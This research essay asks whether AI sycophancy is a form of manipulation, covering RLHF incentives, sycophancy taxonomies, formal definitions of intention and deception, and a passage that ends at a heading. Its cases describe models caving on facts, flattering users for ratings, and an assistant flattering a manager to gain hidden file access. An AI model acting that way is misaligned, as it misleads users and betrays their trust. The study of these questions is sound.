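# Definitions of manipulation by AI systems, and whether sycophancy falls under them

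## Manipulation, sycophancy and the question of degree or kind

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Suppose a man wants his friend to cancel a trip. He can give her good reasons, which is rational persuasion, or threaten to hurt her, which is coercion. He can also exaggerate the trip's dangers, or let her know that he will sulk for weeks if she goes. Most people would call both of these manipulation.

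Researchers and lawmakers now apply the word "manipulation" to AI systems, especially chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to write replies). The word is hard to apply to what researchers call sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users, validate them or praise their work more than the evidence or the work warrants. Sycophancy resembles flattery, which human manipulators often use, but a chatbot that praises everyone may not be pursuing any aim by doing so. Whether sycophancy is a weak form of manipulation or something different depends on how manipulation is defined, and there is no agreed definition.

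The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most philosophers' accounts into three rough families: manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning, tricks the target, or puts pressure on the target. Each family fits some examples and misses others. Exaggerating the dangers of a trip is trickery, while sulking is pressure. The target can see what the sulker is doing, so an account that requires manipulation to be hidden leaves sulking out. Counting all influence between persuasion and coercion as manipulation would include too much. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what he is like from day to day, and he coerces nobody, yet it would be odd to accuse him of manipulation. Each account therefore adds some further condition, and philosophers disagree about which condition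 to add.

The literature on AI is no more settled. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often use "manipulation" to mean influencing someone in pursuit of a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. This definition has two conditions, a goal and a lack of awareness, and a chatbot could meet one without the other.

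### Why training on human approval rewards agreement

Developers typically train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare several responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, so that it can score any response. Then they adjust the chatbot until it tends to produce high-scoring responses. This procedure favors true responses only to the extent that raters recognize and reward the truth.

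Raters reward agreement with the user as well as truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6%.

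How a small preference of this kind turns into a habit is the subject of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In their idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives response y to prompt x with probability

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base is the model before this stage of training, r is the learned reward, β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For prompts in which the user has signalled a false belief, let A be 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if the response corrects it. When β is small, the rate of agreement changes by roughly β · Cov(A, r). This covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting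 responses, where p is the rate of agreement before training. Agreement therefore grows when agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and it hardly changes if the model almost never agreed before training.

To test how often agreement scores higher, the same researchers added a user's mistake to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score, sampling more raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the others. RLHF therefore favours agreement on a large minority of such questions and correction on the rest. Across the whole set, a model trained with RLHF still agreed with users' mistakes more often than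 its predecessor. The 30–40% figure is not an estimate for everyday conversation, because the errors were planted and the responses written to order. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreement because it feels more supportive or because they share the mistake.

### Two senses of sycophancy

The word "sycophant" has always implied a motive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces it to ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who made false accusations for personal advantage. Today it means someone who flatters to get something. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), communication researchers also define human sycophancy as instrumental (it serves some end) and slavish. The paper warns that the concept does not carry over directly to AI systems, arguing that they have no intentions or conscious goals.

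When writers on AI safety adopted the word "sycophant", they still defined it by motive. Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* (2021) compared training a powerful model to an eight-year-old heir hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. The child might hire a Saint, who wants to help, a Schemer, who has his own agenda, or a Sycophant, who does whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Cotra's hypothetical sycophant models "very literally and single-mindedly pursue human approval". She imagined a financial adviser model that puts its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. Such models might also learn to lie and cover up bad news.

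Two years later, Sharma and colleagues kept her wording and defined sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Their tests recorded only outputs, which leaves open whether the models were seeking anything. In one test, they responded to a model's correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

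Most later definitions of sycophancy leave out the motive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives the broad current definition, agreement with users even when it is not warranted. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower one, the average rate at which a model endorses a false belief the user has signalled. Batzner and colleagues prefer a neutral term such as "agreeableness bias" wherever nobody has measured how people perceive the behaviour.

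A Sycophant in Cotra's sense already aims at a state of someone's mind, their approval, so using her sense largely settles whether sycophancy involves an intention to influence. The current sense is better for examining that question because it leaves the answer open.

### What researchers count as sycophancy

Even when sycophancy is treated as a pattern in outputs, researchers have not settled which behaviours count. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them along two dimensions. The first is whether the response concerns the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (traits or emotions). The second is whether it does so explicitly, or implicitly through framing, omission or tone. The table shows the number of papers in each cell, and one paper can fall in several cells.

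| | Position: verifiable | Position: subjective | Person: traits | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Contradicts a correct answer to side with the user's error (44) | Adopts the user's opinion or moral stance (30) | Praises the user's abilities, character or work (12) | Endorses the user's feelings whether or not that is warranted (11) |
| Implicit | Carries on without correcting a flawed premise (11) | Favours the user's leaning by framing or omission (16) | Defers or lowers its standards without open praise (1) | Puts comfort first and avoids upsetting feedback (5) |

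Most of the evidence, then, concerns models that give way on facts. Results from one cell may not hold in another. SycEval, a benchmark of how models respond to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, a benchmark of validation and framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least. (Several US state bills avoid listing behaviours and define sycophancy by its effect on the user's autonomy.)

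The same team surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related topics, including 47 who had written papers in the review. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, and 88.7% that RLHF or similar preference learning is its primary cause. They also rated 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), but agreed little in their ratings. Single-rater reliability was .184, with a 95% confidence interval from .117 to .312. Roughly speaking, less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours, and the rest came from differences between raters and from noise.

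The averaged ratings had a reliability of .960, so another large panel would probably put the behaviours in much the same order. Averaging 106 raters with an individual reliability of only .184 is enough to produce about that figure, so it does not show that any two experts would agree about a given behaviour.

The disagreement centres on implicit behaviours about the person, which experts rated close to neutral (an average of 0.14). They rated explicit behaviours about the person as sycophantic (1.15), along with both explicit (1.13) and implicit (1.20) behaviours about the user's position. The highest-rated item was switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back. Unwarranted praise also scored high, at 1.74.

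### Four constructed cases

These two behaviours, giving way and unwarranted praise, are enough to build test cases that nearly everyone will call sycophancy, at least judging by the system's visible output. The four cases below are hypothetical, and they stipulate facts about the system's internals that would be hard to establish in practice.

- *Caving.* A user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. The model answers 1989, correctly. The user objects that it was surely 1991, and the model apologises and agrees.
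- *Uniform praise.* A writing assistant calls every draft excellent, whoever wrote it and however bad it is.
- *Tailored praise.* A writing assistant infers from users' messages which of them reward flattery with high ratings. It flatters only those users and gives the others a plain assessment.
- *Planned flattery.* An assistant spends a week praising a manager's judgement so that she will later grant its request for access to her company's files. It hides what it wants the access for.

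The "Are you sure?" test is a close counterpart to caving. Tailored praise has a partial counterpart in an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which assistants gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. But the users stated their preference, so the assistants did not have to work out who would reward flattery, and the experiment does not show that they did.

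A reader who saw only the praise could not tell these cases apart. "This is excellent work" might come from the uniform, the tailoring or the planning assistant, and the taxonomy classifies all three as explicit praise of the user's traits. Definitions of manipulation differ on which features beyond the praise itself distinguish the cases.

### Five kinds of definition

Intention-based definitions count influence as manipulation only if the system aims to influence the person affected, called the target. Other definitions require the system to have a target model, an internal representation of what the target believes or wants, and to use it to choose what to say. Outcome-based definitions depend on the effect on the target, such as false beliefs, changed conduct, harm or impaired choice. Process-based definitions depend on how the influence works, especially whether it bypasses or undermines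 the target's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes this approach when it distinguishes manipulation, which compromises reasoning, from persuasion that appeals to reasons and evidence. Incentive-based definitions depend on whether training rewarded the system for changing the target.

Outcome-based definitions and most process-based ones are behavioural, meaning an investigator can apply them without finding out what the system aims at or represents. Incentive-based definitions are neither intention-based nor strictly behavioural. Carroll and colleagues, who treat incentives as one of four axes alongside intent, covertness and harm, point out that a system can have an incentive and never act on it, for instance because its training was too short. A system with random settings could also behave manipulatively by chance, with no incentive to do so. An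 incentive is therefore different from an aim, and an investigator can't identify it from a transcript of the conversation but has to look at how the developers trained the system.

### On one scale, or different in kind

People who call sycophancy "mild manipulation" are claiming that the two differ in degree. Testing that claim requires a definition of manipulation. Two behaviours are *on one scale* under a definition if its decisive condition comes in degrees and both behaviours meet it to some extent. They are *different in kind* if one of them lacks a necessary condition and would still lack it however strong that behaviour became.

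If false belief is the decisive condition, caving and planned flattery differ only in degree, because both produce false beliefs. Caving leaves the user with a wrong date, and planned flattery leaves the manager with a wrong idea of why the assistant is seeking her files. Planned flattery need not rank higher on this scale, since a model that caves over the dose of a drug may do more damage than one that uses flattery to get a folder of invoices. If a hidden further purpose is necessary, uniform praise differs in kind from planned flattery, because it has no such purpose, however lavish it is. The two could still be causally linked, since the same training might produce both.

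A third possibility is that only some sycophancy is manipulation. Sycophancy in the current sense is a pattern in outputs, but a definition of manipulation may depend on internal factors that can differ between systems with identical outputs. If manipulation requires a model of the person being influenced, for example, an assistant that tailors its praise to each user can qualify while one that praises everyone alike does not, even though a given user may read the same words from both.

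The benchmark *CogManip* (2026) lists 15 manipulation strategies, two of which are forms of sycophancy. The first applies when the model's private reasoning marks a user's idea as wrong but its reply endorses the idea anyway. The second, which is close to planned flattery, applies when the reasoning contains an instrumental purpose and the reply uses unrealistic praise to build false trust and advance a preset goal. Applying either rule requires checking the model's reasoning as well as its reply. A model that gives in to the user without any sign in its reasoning that the user is wrong would not meet the first rule.

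All of this assumes that manipulation has necessary conditions, which some philosophers deny. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, holds that manipulation is a cluster concept. In his view, cases resemble the clear examples to different degrees, depending on features such as an intention to influence the target as one would operate a mechanism, getting into her head, exploiting her weaknesses, lack of transparency and unwanted effects on her. No fixed set of these features is both necessary and sufficient, and no clear boundary separates manipulation from other influence. If Cohen is right, nothing strictly differs in kind from manipulation. Planned flattery would have most of the features and be close to the clear examples, while caving would be much further from them, with perhaps an unwanted effect and little else.

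## Definitions that require an intention to influence

Cohen treats an intention to influence as one feature of manipulation among several, but many philosophers require it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), whom Carroll and colleagues quote, define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes Moti Gorin, who defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and Massimo Renzo, who defines it as intentional interference with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short.

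Requiring intention is attractive because it separates manipulation from accident. In the encyclopedia's example, passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but Jones, on his way to a job interview, deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. His push may be no harder than the accidental ones, and it is objectionable because he meant it. Similarly, any assistant that comments on people's work will overpraise some of it by mistake. A definition that counted every such mistake as manipulation would be of little use.

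Intention also helps explain blame. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) point out that people don't usually hold someone responsible for an accident. They cite Cushman (2008), who found that judgements of how wrong an action was depend largely on the agent's state of mind, while judgements about punishment also depend on what the action caused.

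Finally, intention predicts what an agent will do next, because someone who intends an outcome will usually try another route when the first one fails. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to make the user say "banana". The user then asked what to have for breakfast, and GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's message suggested an apple, GPT-4 approved of the apple but kept hinting, now at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. When the message suggested a banana, the hints stopped. Similarly, an overseer who blocks one kind of flattery should expect a substitute if the assistant is after approval, but has no particular reason to expect one if the flattery is only a habit.

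### How much a manipulator has to intend

The strictest definitions require a manipulator to intend what makes the influence objectionable. In Renzo's account, the manipulator wants the target to respond badly to her reasons. Claudia Mills, a philosopher the encyclopedia also quotes, describes a manipulator who offers reasons she knows are bad and disguises them as good ones. An assistant would not meet this requirement if it wanted high ratings but had no preference about whether users misjudged their own drafts.

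The broadest of these definitions counts any intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues report that some researchers have proposed it as a cautious rule for AI systems, but object that it includes too much. A tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises may well aim to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. People can also consent to influence, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. So an intention to influence can't be sufficient for manipulation, though it may be necessary.

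Marcia Baron's version lies between these two. She argues that manipulation requires only "the aim of getting the other person to do what one wants" and recklessness about the means. Her version fits sycophancy best of the three, because an assistant that seeks high ratings and praises drafts without regard to whether they deserve it would meet both conditions. The maths tutor also has an aim, but it isn't reckless if it picks exercises because they help the student learn.

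Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their own intention, and Kate Manne (2014) gives an example that seems to go further. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks don't give her enough attention. Plausibly, the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. If she is right, manipulation does not require conscious intention.

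Someone who defends an intention-based definition can accept that Joan is manipulative, because a person can have an aim without knowing it, though some philosophers might instead deny that she is manipulative. Suppose Joan found out that her relatives would feel equally guilty whatever she sent. If she would then stop buying the extravagant presents, making them feel guilty was one of her reasons, whatever she told herself. On this view, introspection is poor evidence about intention, so a chatbot's statements about whether it wishes to please anyone would count for little.

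### Carroll and colleagues' four axes

The most careful attempt to fit intention into a definition for AI systems comes from Carroll and colleagues, who describe possible notions of manipulation along four axes:

- *Incentives*: changing people's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological states increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: the system can be understood as going through "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective".
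- *Covertness*: the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves the person worse off, which requires a view about how they would have fared without it.

They include intent in order to pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. They also argue that a definition without intent would count accidents. A system that learns by trial and error has to explore, trying actions more or less at random to see which ones are rewarded. If manipulation were any covert and harmful behaviour that training rewards, a system that tried such a behaviour once while exploring would meet the definition, although it seems to have behaved that way "accidentally" and does not do so consistently.

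The exploration argument shows that a definition needs some way to exclude one-off behaviour, but requiring regularity would do that without any mention of planning. Carroll and colleagues contrast random behaviour with behaviour that belongs to a "deliberate, systematic pattern", though a pattern can be systematic without being deliberate. An assistant that calls every draft excellent is behaving systematically, and the argument doesn't help settle whether it is also behaving deliberately.

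Carroll and colleagues also see a drawback to requiring intent. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it or on how much of it a definition should require.

### Formal tests of intention

Several researchers have tried to define precisely what it means for a machine to intend something. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner distinguish intending an action from intending an outcome. An agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and could expect no alternative to turn out better, given its own beliefs and preferences. This definition is easy to meet. If a chatbot picks whichever reply it expects to score best, every reply it gives is an intended action, including one that gives in to the user. The dispute about manipulation is therefore about intended outcomes.

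Their rough idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. They refine this because it fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb and wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would plant it for either death alone. If the bomb could not affect Rufus he would still plant it to kill Sibella, and the other way round, so on the rough idea he intends neither death. The solution is to hold several outcomes fixed at once. An agent that does *a* rather than *a′* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if

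E[u(a)] ≤ E[u(a′), with O fixed at the values that a would give it]

and no smaller set has the same effect. (*O* can also be part of a larger set that meets both conditions, which is how each of the two deaths comes to be intended.) The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it did. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in *O* came out the same anyway. If the alternative is then at least as good, securing *O* was the agent's reason for choosing *a*. To count as intending a particular result, as opposed to affecting whether it happens, the agent must also think that result possible and prefer it to the other possible ones. A surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

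Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) starts from criminal law. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his most basic definition, a system intends a result if it had alternative actions, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action causes the result, and benefits from it. The observation condition is hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot can read the user's next message, but it may never see a rating, and it cannot directly observe whether the user believed its praise. The summary leaves out the comparison with what the system would otherwise have done. A system could meet all four conditions for a beneficial side effect that played no part in its choice.

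Criminal law has a separate category, called oblique or indirect intent, for side effects that someone foresees but doesn't aim at. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't need the passengers to die, but knows they will. Ashton (2021) explains in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* that this can be enough for murder in the UK. He thinks the category is important for algorithms because they are more likely to do criminal things as side effects than as goals. Caving to a user is a natural candidate for oblique intent. If a model gives way to satisfy the user, the user's false belief about the Berlin Wall is at most a side effect, and the model could intend it obliquely only if it represented 1991 as the wrong answer. Philosophers who require the manipulator to aim at the target's bad reasoning would not accept foresight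 as a substitute.

Ward and colleagues build their definition of intention on work by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In their simplest formulation, an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

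Ward and colleagues' definition has two consequences that matter for flattery. First, an agent intends its means as well as its ends, so a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off first. Second, an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes it has no influence over. Ward and colleagues show that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's older definition allows this, using the example of a recommender system that earns reward when the user keeps watching, and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The older definition implies that the system intends her to watch only in the cases where she falls asleep, because that outcome is best for the system, even though the system did nothing to cause it. Ward and colleagues' definition reverses this. By the same reasoning, an assistant that knows a particular user gives everyone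 top marks can't be praising her to get top marks.

### A worked example

Suppose a writing assistant's utility is the rating a user gives it minus a penalty for inaccuracy. For one weak draft, praise gets a rating of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1, while an honest assessment gets a rating of 0.6 and no penalty.

| | Rating depends on the reply | Rating is 0.9 either way |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
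| Honest assessment | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The assistant praises the draft because praise scores 0.8 and honesty scores 0.6. If the rating were certain to be 0.9, honesty would be the better choice, scoring 0.9 to praise's 0.8. The assistant therefore praises the draft at least partly to get the rating.

Another assistant might write the same words because it gains 0.3 from using an encouraging tone and nothing from ratings. Praise is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it and honesty is worth 0, whatever the user does. Guaranteeing the high rating would not change its choice, so the rating is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

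An assistant can also seek a high rating without seeking to mislead. Whether the first assistant intends the user to hold a false belief depends on why she rates it highly. She may do so because she now believes that her draft is excellent. If that belief is held fixed, an honest assessment also gets 0.9, so the belief was a means to the rating and the assistant intended it. She may instead enjoy the warm tone without believing the praise. In that case, an honest assessment still gets 0.6 when her beliefs are held fixed, so the assistant intended to please her but not to mislead her. Renzo's definition could apply to the first case but hardly to the second, while Baron's could apply to both.

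Whether an assistant counts as intending to mislead also depends on which outcomes an investigator treats as separate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner encounter this problem in a version of the trolley case, in which an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it stops because it hits a man. If the model has separate variables for the man being hit and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends his death. Likewise, an investigator who treats "the user is pleased" and "the user is misled" as one outcome will find that flattering assistants intend to mislead, while one who separates them may not.

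### Adapting at run time and adapting in training

In practice, nobody can directly observe a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of their definition. An outcome counts as intended if the system changes its behaviour when an investigator guarantees that outcome. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the system always chooses the best policy under any change to its environment and switches policy only for a strict gain.

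One of their examples involves CoinRun, a video game in which a player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put a coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept moving to the end of the level. Getting the coin made no difference to its behaviour, so the agent had not intended to get it, even though training had rewarded it for doing so. Other agents, trained with the coin in many different places, went after the coin and stopped heading for the end of the level once they came across it.

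An assistant might learn to praise every draft because praise earned high ratings. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, so conversations no longer change them. If this assistant is told that the user will rate it 0.9 whatever it says, it still praises the draft. So at run time, by this test, it does not intend to get the rating.

Suppose instead that the developers may retrain it, with every rating set to 0.9. Ratings no longer favour praise, but the accuracy penalty still counts against it, so training pushes the assistant towards honesty. When optimisation is weak, the formula from Shapira and colleagues puts the change in the rate of praise at about β · p(1 − p) times the gap in reward between praise and honesty. If the assistant began by praising half of all weak drafts, the original gap of 0.2 raises that rate by about 0.05β. With guaranteed ratings the gap is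 −0.1, and the rate falls by about 0.025β. The assistant now passes. (Without an accuracy penalty the gap would be zero and retraining would leave the habit where it was, even though honesty had become just as good. This is why the proof needs its second assumption.)

Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4's adaptation at run time. Allowing retraining goes beyond those tests, and it means that the investigator is testing the process that produced the assistant as well as the assistant itself. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female wasps, and male wasps pollinate them while trying to mate. If the wasps' preferences changed, the orchids would change too over many generations, but nobody concludes that an orchid intends to fool a wasp.

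However, people can be manipulative by habit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A car salesman may have flattered customers for so long that he no longer thinks about why. Most people would still call him manipulative, and he formed the habit only because flattery sold cars. But a human habit is rarely as fixed as the parameters of a released model. If flattery began to lose him sales, the salesman would probably notice and stop, and a person who could not stop would seem more compulsive than manipulative.

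Run time is the better choice for a definition based on intention. Carroll and colleagues locate the planning "in performing the behaviour", which describes the system as it acts rather than during its earlier training. Intention is also useful because it predicts that the system will look for another route, and that prediction concerns what the system will do in the current conversation. An investigator who allows retraining learns what training rewarded. That information is valuable, but the investigator can use it in an incentive-based definition without calling it an intention.

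### Whether language models have intentions

These definitions can apply to language models only if it makes sense to say that a model intends something. Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, warns against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to describe these systems. Other researchers have adopted a definition of lying for language models that leaves out intention, arguing that nobody has clearly defined intention for such models.

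Part of this worry is whether the intentions are real. Carroll and colleagues avoid that question by saying that a system "can be understood as" planning, and they disclaim any view on machine minds or moral status. Intention in this sense describes how the system's behaviour depends on outcomes. That is enough to distinguish planned influence from accidental influence and to predict that the system will turn to other means if one is blocked. But it explains little about blame, which was part of the case for requiring intention. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe.

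Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, suggests that one can impute intention to an AI system from its designers, the purpose of the product, its user or its foreseeable effects. He expects courts to be wary of finding intention in the system itself, since several courts and patent offices have refused to recognise an AI system as an inventor. Imputing intention may be a sensible way to assign liability, but it doesn't help distinguish the four cases, because one company could build the uniform, the tailoring and the planning assistant with the same wish to satisfy customers.

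The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps those that increase purchases. It could end up using methods that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. Some philosophers say such technology manipulates in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm calls its influence "manipulation-like". Someone who thinks no language model has real intentions can adopt these terms, but then planned flattery is only manipulation-like as well. Deciding whether uniform praise also counts as manipulation-like still requires the functional notion of intention.

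The worry about measurement is harder to answer, though Ward and colleagues' method can produce plausible results. In one test, a user told GPT-4 that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When he also wrote that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had been trying to get him to seek help.

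Ward and colleagues also show that the method can go wrong. In another test, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did so. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. A naive reading of this result is that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations, and in both of them the added sentence did more than establish that he already had this knowledge. It may have revealed what the instructions were for, or it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

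A test for flattery would have the same problem. An investigator could tell an assistant that the user has already submitted a top rating and see whether its praise becomes more measured. But that message might also suggest that the user is now ready for criticism, or that someone is running a test. The experiment would need control messages that mention ratings but leave the user's rating open, much as "apple" served as a control for "banana".

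The GPT-4 results are also limited. Each demonstration uses a few short exchanges, and in the banana tests the researchers put the aim into the prompt. The results show that a language model can act on an aim and stop trying once it is achieved, but not that training on human approval gives a model the aim of being approved of. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet the assumptions behind their definition. The *CogManip* benchmark instead looks for a stated purpose in the model's reasoning. This can reveal a plan if the model writes one down, but the absence of a written plan is only weak evidence that the model has none.

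Intention in language models is hard to measure but still meaningful. Two systems that produce the same praise can respond differently when praise no longer affects the rating, and an experiment could in principle detect the difference.

### Verdicts on the four cases

*Planned flattery* is manipulation on every version of the requirement. The assistant would have no reason to flatter the manager if access to her files were certain, and it would probably try something else if flattery failed. It also intends her to decide based on trust it has built for that purpose, while hiding what the access is for. This satisfies even Renzo's demanding condition.

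*Tailored praise* probably meets the requirement too, in Baron's sense. The assistant flatters only the users who reward flattery, which suggests that it does so to get the rating, and it is reckless about whether the praise is accurate. However, it might instead have learned a fixed rule, such as flattering anyone whose messages resemble those of people who gave high ratings in the past. Its praise would then vary from user to user without depending on what the praise would achieve. One test is to take a user who loves flattery, guarantee her rating whatever the assistant says, and see whether it gives her the plain assessment. If it still flatters her, it has a more complicated habit than an assistant that flatters everyone, but no more of an intention to influence.

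Uniform praise does not meet an intention-based definition at run time, because the system would give the same praise however the user responded. Under such a definition, it therefore differs in kind from planned flattery. It would meet the definition only if the investigator allowed retraining and training had favoured praise because of the ratings it earned.

*Caving* may or may not meet these definitions, because the case does not specify why the model gives in. If it apologises whenever a user objects, it should be treated like the assistant that praises everything. If it gives in only when that would placate the user, and keeps to 1989 when the user will be content either way, it is aiming at the user's approval and is reckless about the date. The "Are you sure?" test can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not vary whether giving in would win approval.

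## Definitions that require a model of the target's beliefs

An agent can intend to influence someone without knowing anything about what that person thinks. A toddler who screams until her father gives her a biscuit wants to change what he does, and she stops once she has it, so she meets the tests of intention described above even if she has no idea what he believes. Most people would hesitate to call her manipulative until she is a little older and has noticed that he gives in faster when her grandparents are watching.

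Some accounts of manipulation seem to require the manipulator to model the target's beliefs. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) describes an early account by Joel Rudinow (1978), in which one person manoeuvres another into a situation where she has very few options, so he has to foresee which options she will notice and which she will rule out. In Claudia Mills's account, a manipulator disguises bad reasons as good ones, so he has to know which bad reasons the target would mistake for good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that a hypothetical Irving might use to change Tonya's plans. He can play on one of her fears or convince her that her friends will reject her, but only if he picks the right fear and the right friends.

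A target-model definition counts influence as manipulation only if the influencer represents what the target believes or wants and chooses its words accordingly. This capacity is worth worrying about because a system that has it can choose the argument most likely to work on someone and drop it when that person sees through it, whereas people can learn to ignore a system that always uses the same tactic.

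However, some manipulation requires very little knowledge of the target. Nagging is also on the encyclopedia's list, and a person can nag someone they know almost nothing about. Other tactics exploit weaknesses that most people share. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon can use this on a patient he has never met because he has a model of people in general. A definition that requires a model of the target's beliefs therefore has to specify whether a general model is enough.

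### What the definition of deception requires

Deception is a close relative of manipulation, and researchers have defined it formally. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate and apply to two small games. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

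1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about φ, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief, like intention, is defined here by behaviour alone. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

In one of the games, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium, T attacks if and only if S retreats. A weak S therefore defends, because it gets 2 points for defending and would get only 1 for retreating. T then acts as it would have if it had seen that S was strong, which means that T falsely believes S is strong.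 If T were certain not to attack, the weak S would retreat and get all 3 points, so it defends in order to prevent the attack.

Only the intention condition applies to manipulation in general, while false belief and insincerity are specific to trickery. For example, a man who sulks until his friend cancels her trip may manipulate her without causing her to believe anything false or telling her anything he doesn't believe himself.

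The definition doesn't require S to represent what T believes, either. S has to respond to how T's decision depends on S's move, but it could have learned by trial and error that defending works. A requirement that S model T's beliefs would therefore have to be added. One way to state it is to apply the behavioural notion of belief a second time. S has a model of T's belief about φ if S acts as though it had observed that T believes φ, and would act differently had it observed that T does not. An investigator could test this by telling a writing assistant that the author already knows her draft is weak and checking whether the assistant's response changes.

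### Cues, witnesses and targets

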